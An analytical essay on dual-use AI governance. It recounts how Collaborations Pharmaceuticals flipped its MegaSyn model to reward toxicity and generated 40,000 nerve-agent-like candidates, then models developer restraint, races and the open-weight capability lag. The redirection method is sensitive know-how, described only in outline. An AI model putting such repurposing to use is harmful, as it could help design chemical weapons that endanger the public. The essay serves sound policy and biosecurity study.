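# Whether ethics review and self-restraint by AI developers can substitute for external controls on dual-use model outputs

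## What did the drug-discovery company do when it stopped, and what did stopping prevent?

Artificial intelligence models can propose drug molecules, write genetic sequences and find flaws in software, and an attacker could use any of these abilities. A model that predicts which molecules would poison a patient helps chemists avoid them, but could also help someone find them. Researchers use the term "dual use" for knowledge, tools or results that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Governments have usually controlled dual-use science through things that inspectors can count or visit, such as chemicals, equipment and laboratories. An AI model's results are files, which a company can produce in an ordinary office without asking anyone. At least at first, the people who run the model decide what to generate, keep and publish.

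People disagree about how far society can rely on AI developers' decisions to restrain themselves. Some argue that responsible developers with good ethical advice can manage much of the danger themselves. Others argue that only laws, audits and controls on materials will be enough, because some developers will decide differently. A small company in North Carolina became a standard example in this dispute after it generated thousands of potentially lethal designs in one night in 2021 and then chose to go no further.

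### The invitation and the run

Sean Ekins founded Collaborations Pharmaceuticals in Raleigh, North Carolina, in 2015 to search for medicines by computer, mainly for rare diseases that larger firms ignore. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years called Convergence, where scientists and disarmament experts discuss what advances in chemistry and biology could mean for the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The organisers invited the company to explain how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI, and the invitation led to the experiment. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* dates the request to 2020, while Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), a radio documentary with interviews of the scientists, dates it to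 2021.

Ekins and Fabio Urbina, the senior scientist who wrote the code, said they had never considered the question, although the company had worked on Ebola and on neurotoxins. Urbina told Chemistry World that once they did, they came up with an answer in less than five minutes of conversation. Ekins told Radiolab that they were running out of time before the conference and that he had not given the idea much thought.

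MegaSyn, the company's commercial molecule generator, assembles new molecules, and other models score each one by predicting from its structure how it would behave in the body. The program normally rewards predicted activity against a disease and penalises predicted toxicity, so over many rounds the search moves towards molecules that look both useful and safe. For the conference, the team changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity as well, and steered the search towards compounds like VX, a nerve agent that can kill a person with a few milligrams.

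Urbina left the program running and went home. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the range the team had set. These were model outputs, a term for anything an AI model produces, such as text, code, a molecule design or a genetic sequence. Each was a structure in a file with a predicted score, and the company had none of the actual substances.

When Ekins and Urbina looked up some of the highest-scoring structures in public databases, they found VX and several other known chemical warfare agents, none of which had been in the training data. Many of the other structures were new, and the model predicted that a good number of these would be more toxic than VX. The matches with known agents are the experiment's strongest evidence because they were the team's only comparison of the program's output with anything in the real world. Urbina told Chemistry World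 that the matches showed the search had reached the right area and was not producing nonsense.

Urbina was unsettled by how familiar the work felt, and told Scientific American that the run was no different from the company's usual work. The company had earlier used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body as VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. A single program did both the civilian and the military work, and the difference was a small change in what its users set it to favor. Discussions of dual use often bring to mind two related technologies instead, such as nuclear power and nuclear bombs.

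### Where the company stopped

According to Scientific American, Ekins and Urbina wondered whether running the program had already crossed an ethical boundary, and they decided not to narrow the results any further by computer or test any of the substances. Ekins recalled on Radiolab that he lost sleep over it. They considered deleting the file but kept it, and Urbina encrypted it on a computer with no internet connection.

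The company's decision to stop was self-restraint, meaning a developer's own choice, without a legal duty, not to build, run, narrow, test, publish or release something that it could. It was voluntary mostly with respect to the work that could have continued on the computer. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a law kept the two scientists from sorting their list further, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, already restricted making the substances.

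Between a piece of software and a poisoning there are several steps, and each asks for different skills and resources.

| Step | What someone has to do | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Build or adapt a program that proposes and scores molecules | Adapted its own program for one run |
| Output | Run the program and collect the candidates | Generated 40,000 scored structures |
| Shortlist | Pick out the few candidates that a chemist could realistically make and that might work | Looked up some top scorers in public databases, then stopped |
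| Physical substance | Make a candidate, handle it safely and confirm its properties | Did not attempt it |
| Use | Turn the substance into a weapon and deliver it | Did not attempt it |

The company stopped after generating candidate molecules but before narrowing them to a shortlist, though these stages are less distinct than they appear in the table. The program had already scored the candidates, and the scientists had skimmed the top of the list. They did not do the more demanding part of the sorting, and they chose not to use existing software that estimates whether a chemist could make a given molecule.

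That omission limited the danger. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology, who co-chaired a study of AI in the life sciences for the US National Academies, spoke about filtering at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025) ("in silico" means done on a computer). She said the ability to filter candidates well matters more than the ability to design them, because a strong filter reduces the laboratory work that follows. She was speaking about biological design, but the reasoning also applies to chemistry. Anyone using the company's list of 40,000 structures, many of them probably wrong, would still have a great deal of work to do. A list of twenty that a competent chemist could make would have been far more dangerous, and the company never produced one.

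### What it withheld and what it left open

Stopping prevented the company from producing a usable shortlist and from confirming in the laboratory which predictions were true. The team described the experiment in a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They let the journal's reviewers see details of the method but left them out of the published comment.

Later the same month, Ekins and his colleagues briefed staff of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council by video. The officials asked whether the information was secure, and then whether they could have the data. Ekins refused to share it, as he had when other scientists asked. He told Radiolab he refused because chemists who saw the list would work out which molecules were easiest to make, and he did not want to be responsible for what came next.

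Ekins told the National Academies workshop that some of the people who had contacted him wanted to use the technology for malicious purposes, including designing chemical weapons, and that he had turned them down. The company had the capability they wanted and did not help them, which is the most direct evidence that restraint prevented anything. However, this evidence rests on his word, and nobody has reported what those people did next.

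Anyone seeking the same results could have looked elsewhere. The team had built MegaSyn on open-source software, similar programs were freely available, and the toxicity data came from public sources. There was also a large commercial market for made-to-order molecules, which the team considered poorly regulated. Ekins said on Radiolab that other people might already have done the same thing, and that nobody controlled who held the tools. Chris von Csefalvay, who wrote a long response to the team's comment, agreed with Ekins on this but on little else. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) says that almost anyone in computational drug design already knew a model could be reversed to seek toxicity.

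Keeping a result secret protects the public only to about the extent that an outsider would struggle to produce an equivalent. The raw list would have been easy to reproduce, since the company had needed only one night, some existing software and staff who knew how to use it. Confirmed laboratory results would have been very hard to reproduce, but the company had none to protect. Its restraint was most effective over the things it never made. Keeping the existing list secret has depended since then on an encrypted file and on the continuing judgement of the people who hold it.

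Publication then spread the idea, which was the easiest part to pass on. Urbina told Radiolab that the researchers worried they would "inspire instead of prevent", and they conceded in their comment that erasing the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to get them again. They decided that warning other companies and governments was worth the risk, and that they could do so without specifics. They later shared some further details of the experiment in a follow-up article. They had no outside rule for how much to disclose, so they decided this themselves.

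### Who reviewed the work, and when

An ethics review is a structured judgement, by a person or a committee, on whether work should proceed and under what conditions. The MegaSyn run had no such review beforehand. "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," Ekins said at the National Academies workshop. He said he had no training in dual-use questions, had not weighed the benefits against the risks, and had no plan for limiting the danger.

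Review began only when the team wanted to publish, but it was then fairly thorough. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins, reports that before submission the authors censored the text themselves and Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved it. The journal's editor and reviewers then cut further details that the authors had been willing to print. The process took five months. The journal then accidentally released the article before telling the authors, and it stayed openly available for a month while the press and government agencies picked it up.

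The authors were worried and had good reason to be careful, and an arms-control institute looked over their text, but the journal's editor and reviewers still cut material they thought should not be published. If the authors had relied on self-restraint alone, they would have published more. The editor and reviewers made a difference because they could insist on cuts, even though that power came from the journal's control over what it publishes and not from any law.

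The process had weaknesses too. Spiez had commissioned the talk, and Cédric Invernizzi, one of the comment's four authors, worked there, so the laboratory was judging a project it had taken part in. But it also knew far more about chemical weapons than a typical university committee would, and that expertise may have mattered more than independence at that stage. The accidental release is harder to excuse, since a review can decide what a text contains without controlling when it is released.

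The larger limitation was timing. Participants at the National Academies workshop distinguished upstream oversight, which covers decisions before and during research, from downstream decisions about sharing completed work. All the review of the MegaSyn comment was downstream. Spiez, the editor and the reviewers could influence what was published about the 40,000 molecules, but by the time they saw the text, the molecules were already on Urbina's computer.

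Urbina told Chemistry World that the team had looked for guidance on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry and found none. Shahar Avin, who studies risk mitigation at the University of Cambridge, was less forgiving. He considered switching a model from avoiding toxicity to seeking it an obvious "red team" exercise, in which developers deliberately look for ways others could abuse their product. Because the company thought of it only after an outside invitation, he concluded that the field had done little to build responsible habits. He pointed to a British start-up programme he advises, where every new company must answer questions about misuse in its first weeks. The two views are compatible, since the company could hardly follow guidance that didn't exist, and people in the field won't write any if they never ask how their work could be misused.

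The case involved almost no external control, meaning a constraint that a body outside the developer sets and can enforce, such as a law, a licence, a treaty duty or a condition of funding. In the exchange with the White House, officials from two of the most powerful offices in the US government asked a private company for a list of potential chemical weapons. The company declined, and by Ekins's account the officials said they would have to accept that. Even if he was right to refuse, the decision was his. The published accounts mention no official who could have stopped him in time if he had been willing to give the list to anyone who asked.

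### How much danger was there to prevent?

All of this assumes that the molecules were dangerous, but nobody knows whether they were. A model predicted their toxicity, and no laboratory has confirmed the predictions. Urbina acknowledged to Chemistry World that the list must contain false positives, but said something on it could well be more potent than VX. The experiment showed that a drug-design program is easy to redirect, but not that the new structures would be as toxic as predicted, or even that a chemist could make them.

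Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, thought the comment was too alarmist. She told Scientific American that in the history of weapons programmes, things that looked possible in theory had repeatedly proved impossible in practice. Scientists who tried to make known agents more harmful through small changes often failed. On Radiolab, she compared the company's results to a list of ingredients for a cake, and the presenter added that baking this one would need a top chef and a full kitchen staff.

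Von Csefalvay reaches a similar conclusion by considering the software's limits. Models of this kind cannot reliably predict whether anyone could make a molecule at reasonable cost, and many drug candidates that looked excellent on a computer failed later. A weapon also needs properties other than toxicity. He sees little demand for a more poisonous agent, because existing ones are lethal enough for anybody who wants to kill. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee who writes on scientific ethics, made the same point to Chemistry World, adding that good chemists were designing new molecules long before AI. If they are right, the prediction that sounded worst in the press, that the program had found molecules deadlier than VX, may be the least important part of the story, even if it is accurate.

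Others have since repeated the argument that having a design for a compound is far from having the compound. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the security scholar Margaret Kosal accepted that AI might lower the barriers for a highly motivated group such as a state programme, but said that making the compounds and handling them safely would still take advanced expertise and materials. She expected new compounds to be harder to work with than known ones, since nobody has yet studied their properties. Legitimate drug design runs into the same obstacle. In *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) warn that a molecule can meet a model's criteria and still be physically impossible or too hard for chemists to make. They found no small molecule that a generative model had designed against a truly novel target of the hardest kind in cancer and that had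 so far reached the clinic. The comparison with poisons is loose because these targets are exceptionally difficult, but it does suggest that skilled people with money and good intentions still struggle to turn outputs into substances.

Elana Fertig, a specialist in quantitative cancer research at Johns Hopkins University, acknowledged the difficulties but told Scientific American that a machine that produces so many hazardous candidates so quickly could still shorten the path to a weapon. A tool can be useful without being right every time, as Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center said of biological design software at the National Academies workshop. Stuart replied that the threat from someone without a laboratory remains much more limited, but she also observed that research groups increasingly combine computing and laboratory work.

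The critics of the MegaSyn comment wrote in 2022, and the gap they described has been narrowing since, at least in biology. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper on the advance review of models trained on biological data, describes how such models let researchers replace a growing share of trial-and-error experiments with predictions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and von Csefalvay relied on this part of the process for reassurance. Someone would still need to make and handle the substance, but the predictions may reduce the number of failures along the way.

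Neither side's argument suggests that the company's decision was a strong barrier. If the critics are right that the main difficulty is making the weapon, the public was fairly safe from the list whether or not the company locked it up. If Fertig is right that fast generation matters, the list was worth locking up, but another group could generate a similar one just as fast. The decision probably mattered most at the shortlist stage, where further computing could have replaced some of the judgement that an attacker would otherwise need from an experienced chemist. It is impossible to say how much it mattered there without doing that computing.

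That difficulty is behind a disagreement about whether the company stopped too soon. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, defended the scientists without reservation, telling Scientific American that once they could show a potential threat, their duty was to take it no further. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected that the experiment had left the practical question unanswered. She thought it would be premature to regulate the technology before someone showed that it could readily lead to weapons, but Wolpe thought the scientists should not produce that evidence.

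Wolpe has the stronger argument where a private company is concerned. A drug firm with no oversight and no training in the subject was a poor place to find out whether a new nerve agent works. But restraint by the people who know most about a danger leaves everyone else unsure how large it is. A government laboratory with legal authority and secure facilities might be able to settle such a question. The government asked for the data and did not get it, so the company's caution also left the question unresolved.

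### What the authors asked for afterwards

Publishing the work drew attention. Ekins's slides list invitations and calls over the following months from the FBI, a workshop of the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty, and the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. Companies also wrote to propose collaborations. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, a co-author of the comment, told Scientific American that she hoped the research would be a starting point for policy.

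Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) returned to the subject that July in *A teachable moment for dual-use*, published in the same journal. The following March, in *There's a 'ChatGPT' for biology. What could go wrong?*, Ekins, Lentzos and colleagues (2023) extended the warning to software that designs proteins, which they thought could help fight disease but also open significant opportunities for misuse. An excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *AI can generate new protein patterns in seconds. What are the risks?* (2023) includes a short code for developers, "stop, look, and listen". Its first step is to stop and consider whether a new tool has a dual use before starting the work, whereas the company had paused only afterwards.

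Their fullest list of proposals, from early 2023, has ten items. Ekins reproduces it in his slides, with the question "Self regulation, anyone?" beneath it. They proposed more ethics training for computing students, more training for company scientists in spotting dual use, advice from outside ethics experts, and professional guidelines as a model for the field. They also wanted a human to stay involved in operating such systems and researchers to state the potential for misuse in their publications. To limit access, developers could put users on a waiting list and vet them, or let them send requests to a model through a controlled interface without giving them a copy. Developers could also train models on encrypted data. The tenth item is regulation of software and applications in industry and universities, to restrict access to tools, knowledge and expertise.

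Ekins and his colleagues, the people best known for restraining themselves, asked for both self-restraint and external controls. Their first nine proposals depend on someone choosing to adopt them, although a government could make some of them compulsory. Only the tenth could constrain a developer who ignored the other nine. The group promised to put any model they opened to the public behind an interface, but a company cannot do the same for open-source programs that resemble its own.

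Von Csefalvay rejected all of these measures, voluntary and compulsory alike. He argued that any restriction would burden the people who use these tools for benign purposes, who are the majority, while a state or a well-funded group with scientists and laboratories would get around it. This is a serious point about determined states, but it is weaker against the individuals who wrote to Ekins. Someone who has to ask a company for help presumably lacks a state's chemists, and modest obstacles may be enough to stop them. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology that opens with the MegaSyn case, makes a different criticism. It argues that good intentions and better training are not enough to govern new biosecurity threats, and that governance must also address the social contexts in which scientists work. The case gives that view some support, because Ekins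 and Urbina had good intentions throughout, yet nothing in their ordinary work had led them to ask how it could be misused until a Swiss government laboratory did.

Ekins has become less sure of what he did. In later slides he credits publication with getting more people to engage with dual use, but also asks whether he should have published at all. At the National Academies workshop he said that he would probably not have published the original comment if he had foreseen the consequences. He now calls for oversight of computer-based research that others could use to design chemical or biological agents, and for an assessment of benefits and risks before such work begins, starting with "Should the work even be done?" He also worries that restrictions on AI could become part of a wider attack on science. In 2021 Ekins was the only person in a position to ask the company whether the work should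 be done before the run, and he had a conference deadline approaching and a program that needed only a small change.

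## What can one developer's restraint achieve when others may act differently?

In 2021 Sean Ekins could decide what his own company did with its list of toxic molecules, but not what others did with similar software and the same public data. How much his decision protected the public depends on how many others could have done the same work, why they might have done it, and how soon. Researchers at Oxford University have built two simple mathematical models that help with these questions. One describes well-meaning people who disagree about whether an action is safe, and the other describes competitors who knowingly take risks to stay ahead.

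### Well-meaning people and the unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate the curse, which is that a group will take an action too often when any one member can take it alone.

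In their model, N people each consider the same action, and all of them want what is best for everybody. The action has a true value that nobody knows. Each person forms an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative, anyone who goes ahead has made a mistake. If each person has a chance p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is

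P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When several developers independently judge whether an action is harmful, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead rises towards certainty as their number grows. Suppose their errors in estimating the harm follow a normal distribution, and the true harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. A single developer would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, but among four developers the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The group's average estimate may be accurate, but the outcome depends on its most optimistic member. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

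Publishing the MegaSyn experiment fits the unilateralist's curse fairly well. Many computational chemists could have published a similar experiment, and presumably most of them meant no harm. The people who asked Ekins for help with chemical weapons don't fit it, because they had not misjudged the common good. The curse is a mild version of the problem, since better advice or more humility among developers would not stop people like them.

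Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. One of the three ways they describe to do this is for people to share their information and reasoning before deciding. But people may not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is the act in dispute. Ekins, for example, could hardly have sent his list to other chemists to ask how dangerous it was.

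A person can also correct for the curse on their own, by asking what the action would be worth if everybody else had considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should proceed on any positive estimate, one of two people should act only on an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and one of four should require a full standard deviation. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues on similar grounds that the curse is not a flaw of collective action that afflicts all agents. That is right in principle, but the correction usually requires an estimate of how many others could act, and an AI developer may have little idea of that number. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the calculation in practice.

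The third remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to let someone else decide and to comply even while disagreeing ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias toward acting, because only one person's error would count. A majority vote does better, and so might an existing law or custom. The theory therefore supports external controls, with two qualifications. National laws can recreate the problem between countries, because the country that judges an action most favourably is the most likely to allow it. The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree, so a single government can block a treaty that every signatory must ratify.

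One objection is that people who defied the majority have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and his co-authors accept that acting alone may have benefited humanity overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as evidence against their principle. The objection is strongest where institutions are suppressing useful ideas and weaker for a weapon design, because one wrong release could do far more harm than a delay to a useful discovery usually does.

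### What one abstention changes

Suppose ten developers could each release something dangerous, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If one of them makes and keeps a promise not to, the chance falls only to about 37%. With only two developers, the same promise cuts the chance almost in half. The result also changes if developers tend to reach the same judgement, or if one is much more likely to succeed than the others.

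| Situation | Chance that someone proceeds | Chance if one developer abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent developers, 5% each | 40% | 37% |
| Two independent developers, 5% each | 9.75% | 5% |
| Ten developers whose judgements partly move together | 33% | 31% |
| Ten developers who always judge alike | 5% | 5% |
| One strong developer at 30%, nine weak ones at 1% each | 36% | 9% if the strong one abstains |

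In the third row, all ten developers see the same evidence, which looks reassuring half the time. When it does, each has a 10% chance of going ahead; otherwise none does. Shared judgement makes it less likely that anyone proceeds, but it also makes a single abstention less useful, because when one developer is tempted to proceed, the others are likely to be tempted too. The last row shows the opposite case, in which one developer is so far ahead that its decision largely determines whether anyone proceeds.

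The first row can make restraint look weaker than it is. Abstaining lowers the risk by only three percentage points partly because the developer was unlikely to proceed anyway. If a developer that was certain to release something abstains, and the others judge independently, the risk falls from 100% to 37%, so in 63% of cases nobody else would have released it. That 63% drops to 39% when developers' judgements are partly correlated and to zero when they always match. AI companies read much of the same research and sell to many of the same customers, so their judgements are probably far from independent.

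The chance that at least one developer goes ahead also grows over time. If the ten developers face the same choice again each year, it reaches about 79% after three years, or about 75% if one of them always abstains.

### When developers compete

A company may understand a danger and still take the risk because being careful would mean losing the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team chooses only its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

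A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. If every team knows every team's ability, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1, so a team with a small lead takes few precautions. At the level the leader chooses, the second team could win only by dropping so many precautions that winning would not be worthwhile.

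The formulas give the following risks of disaster when enmity is at its maximum (e = 1) and the range of ability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution (μ = 2).

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this model, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances. Halving the enmity among five teams that know nothing about any team's ability, including their own, lowers the risk from 60%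 to 20%.

Under the same formulas, one careful team achieves little by itself. Suppose one of those five teams adopts total safety while the other four stay at the equilibrium safety level of 0.4. The careful team wins about 3% of the time instead of 20%, and the risk of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%. If it leaves the race and the other four adjust, the risk falls to 50%, mostly because the others take more care when they have one fewer competitor.

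Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would have only vague information about one another, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their safety levels gradually. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, readers added that some safety work makes a product more effective, and one suggested including a government regulator. The model also has only one prize, and the disaster comes from the winner's own system. But someone who wants to misuse an AI system needs only one that is good enough, and the developer in second or fifth place may supply it. A careful winner would therefore offer less protection against the misuse of dual-use outputs than against the disaster in the model.

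In the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) lists five conditions under which individual restraint fails: there are many independent actors, their choices harm others, each does better by defecting whatever the others do, all end up worse off when everyone defects, and agreements are hard to enforce. Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five, and that coordination is harder than it was for nuclear weapons. The third condition is the most doubtful, because a developer that customers trust may benefit from being careful. A law with real penalties could change both that condition and the fifth by making defection less attractive.

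### How much time does holding back buy?

A developer's restraint can delay the release of a dangerous capability even if others eventually release it. Suppose the leading developer could release the capability today but holds back, and its nearest rival releases it as soon as it can. The delay is then the shorter of the leader's wait and the rival's lag. For example, if the rival is four months behind, holding back for a year gains only four months unless the rival also waits.

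Among the leading developers, T may be only a few weeks. On an index of capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on the same day in February 2026 scored 155.9 and 155.3, and one that Google released two weeks later scored 156.6. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in each score. Computer security shows a similar pattern. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded its earlier trend for attack skills. Both models appeared in April 2026, so neither company alone could have kept that level of ability out of the world for long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in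 a later round of the institute's simulated network attacks.

The gap is longer for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It also matters more, because a developer can withdraw access to a closed model but can't recall downloaded copies of an open one. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on security tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Across general tests, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026, or six months on a stricter definition of catching up. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

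The most recent figure is shorter. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, reports an analysis by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, which found that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Most of the open-weight models Raschka examined were two to six months behind closed models when they came out.

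These estimates may make the gap look smaller than it is. Developers can tune a model to do well on published tests, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Epoch AI adds that leading companies do not always release their best models. General scores can also hide a particular weakness. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was well behind in finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI warns against applying its security figures to other abilities, so they are of little use for judging the gap in chemistry or biology. For a list like the one MegaSyn generated, T was probably close to zero.

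Someone who has a model may also be unable to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader. A lone attacker may therefore have to wait longer than a company or a state, unless a hosting firm rents out access.

A lead of four to seven months gives defenders who have the newest models a real advantage, but it lasts only while they keep using it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of security task a leading model could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, tools four to seven months behind can handle tasks only about half to a third as long as the newest ones can. Even publishing a fix may not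 be enough, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 finding that an open model could exploit security fixes before users received them. A new poison has no equivalent of a software patch, so in chemistry the time would have to go into controlling ingredients or preparing treatments.

Holding back a model can change T. Rivals study released models and sometimes train their own on the answers, which they can't do with a model they have never used. All the figures above come from a period when the leading companies released most of what they built, so a longer period of restraint might widen the gap, though nobody has measured by how much.

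### "If we do not, someone else will"

Developers and politicians often argue that restraint is pointless because a rival will soon go ahead anyway. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States should not slow development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Used this way, the argument counts against national laws as much as against voluntary restraint.

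To judge what restraint will achieve, a developer has to predict what others will do, and the prediction may be wrong. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which Bostrom and colleagues credit with setting off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat was right that other scientists were doing similar experiments but wrong about how close Germany was to a bomb, and he left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated the threat. Predictions about AI are often more reliable, because researchers can test rival models and measure how far behind they are.

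Holding back may still make a difference even if others do eventually go ahead. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, gives the example of scientists who made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 they and others in the field agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. Douglas argues that months or years can be long enough to write new rules or develop defences. He adds that even small delays might accumulate, since later discoveries build on earlier ones.

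Douglas also gives a moral reason to abstain even when abstaining makes no practical difference. Many people think they should limit their carbon emissions, even though one person's share hardly affects the climate, because they do not want to be part of a group that together causes serious harm. A scientist or company could refuse to join dangerous work for the same reason. This is a good reason for a developer to abstain, but abstaining does not make the public safer if others continue the work.

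The strongest reply is that a careful developer should stay in the race so that a careless one does not win. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win, and the risk of disaster is 10% if the careful one wins and 60% if the other does. The overall risk is 35%, but it rises to 60% if the careful developer withdraws. This argument assumes that the careful developer stays careful under competitive pressure, which Armstrong and his co-authors give reasons to doubt. Some developers now make parts of their safety promises depend on what rivals do, so that pressure can weaken the promises themselves.

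The rapid spread of AI abilities also weakens the case for racing. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and argues that such a brief lead does not justify giving up safety rules. If a rival will catch up in four months, restraint gains a delay of about four months, and racing gains a lead of about the same length. Anyone who thinks the delay has no value needs to explain why the lead is so valuable. One possible reason is that a short lead could be decisive, as in the race model, where the first team to finish takes everything. However, Abiri argues for stronger regulation and does not rely on companies to restrain themselves.

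A developer might instead say that preventing misuse is the government's job. Philosophers call this a division of moral labour, as when lawyers argue for their own clients and leave the courts to ensure a fair result. Douglas sees advantages in it. Specialists could judge how others might misuse research, scientists would not have to repeat the specialists' assessments, and one body could assess a whole type of research at once.

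But the arrangement works only if the government makes these judgements, and Douglas found that for many kinds of dual-use research no official body was doing so. He also argues that scientists should do at least a quick check of their own where the danger is clear and severe, since this would happen rarely and take little effort. Most dual-use problems worth arguing about involve that kind of danger. On this view, stronger external controls would relieve developers of much, but not all, of the work of judging misuse, and developers without such controls have more of it to do themselves.

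### How restraint can change what others do

A developer that abstains may do more good by influencing other developers than through its own abstention alone. In the example with ten developers, one abstention lowers the risk from 40% to 37%. If that abstention also leads each of the other nine to halve its chance of going ahead, the risk falls to about 20%.

Scientists have sometimes influenced one another in this way. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research combining DNA from different sources, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February. A group of scientific journals later agreed to screen papers for dangerous information, after publication of two studies that some people thought could help weapons makers. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the journals' procedures may have helped against the unilateralist's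 curse, though they had no legal force. In each case the people who had to cooperate could find one another and agree on what to give up.

Publicizing a decision to abstain can also increase the risk. If the announcement draws attention to a dangerous possibility and raises each of the other nine developers' chances from 5% to 7%, the risk rises to about 48%, which is higher than if the first developer had never abstained. The MegaSyn team had the same worry when they published. A company that says it has built something too dangerous to release, as Anthropic did with a model in 2026, also tells its rivals what is possible and roughly how far ahead it is. In the race model, such information usually increases the danger. However, Armstrong and his co-authors note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

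Know-how can stay secret for a long time, but outsiders may still work it out. Until the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was keeping the public out of decisions about the Cold War. They thought the benefit of publishing outweighed the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

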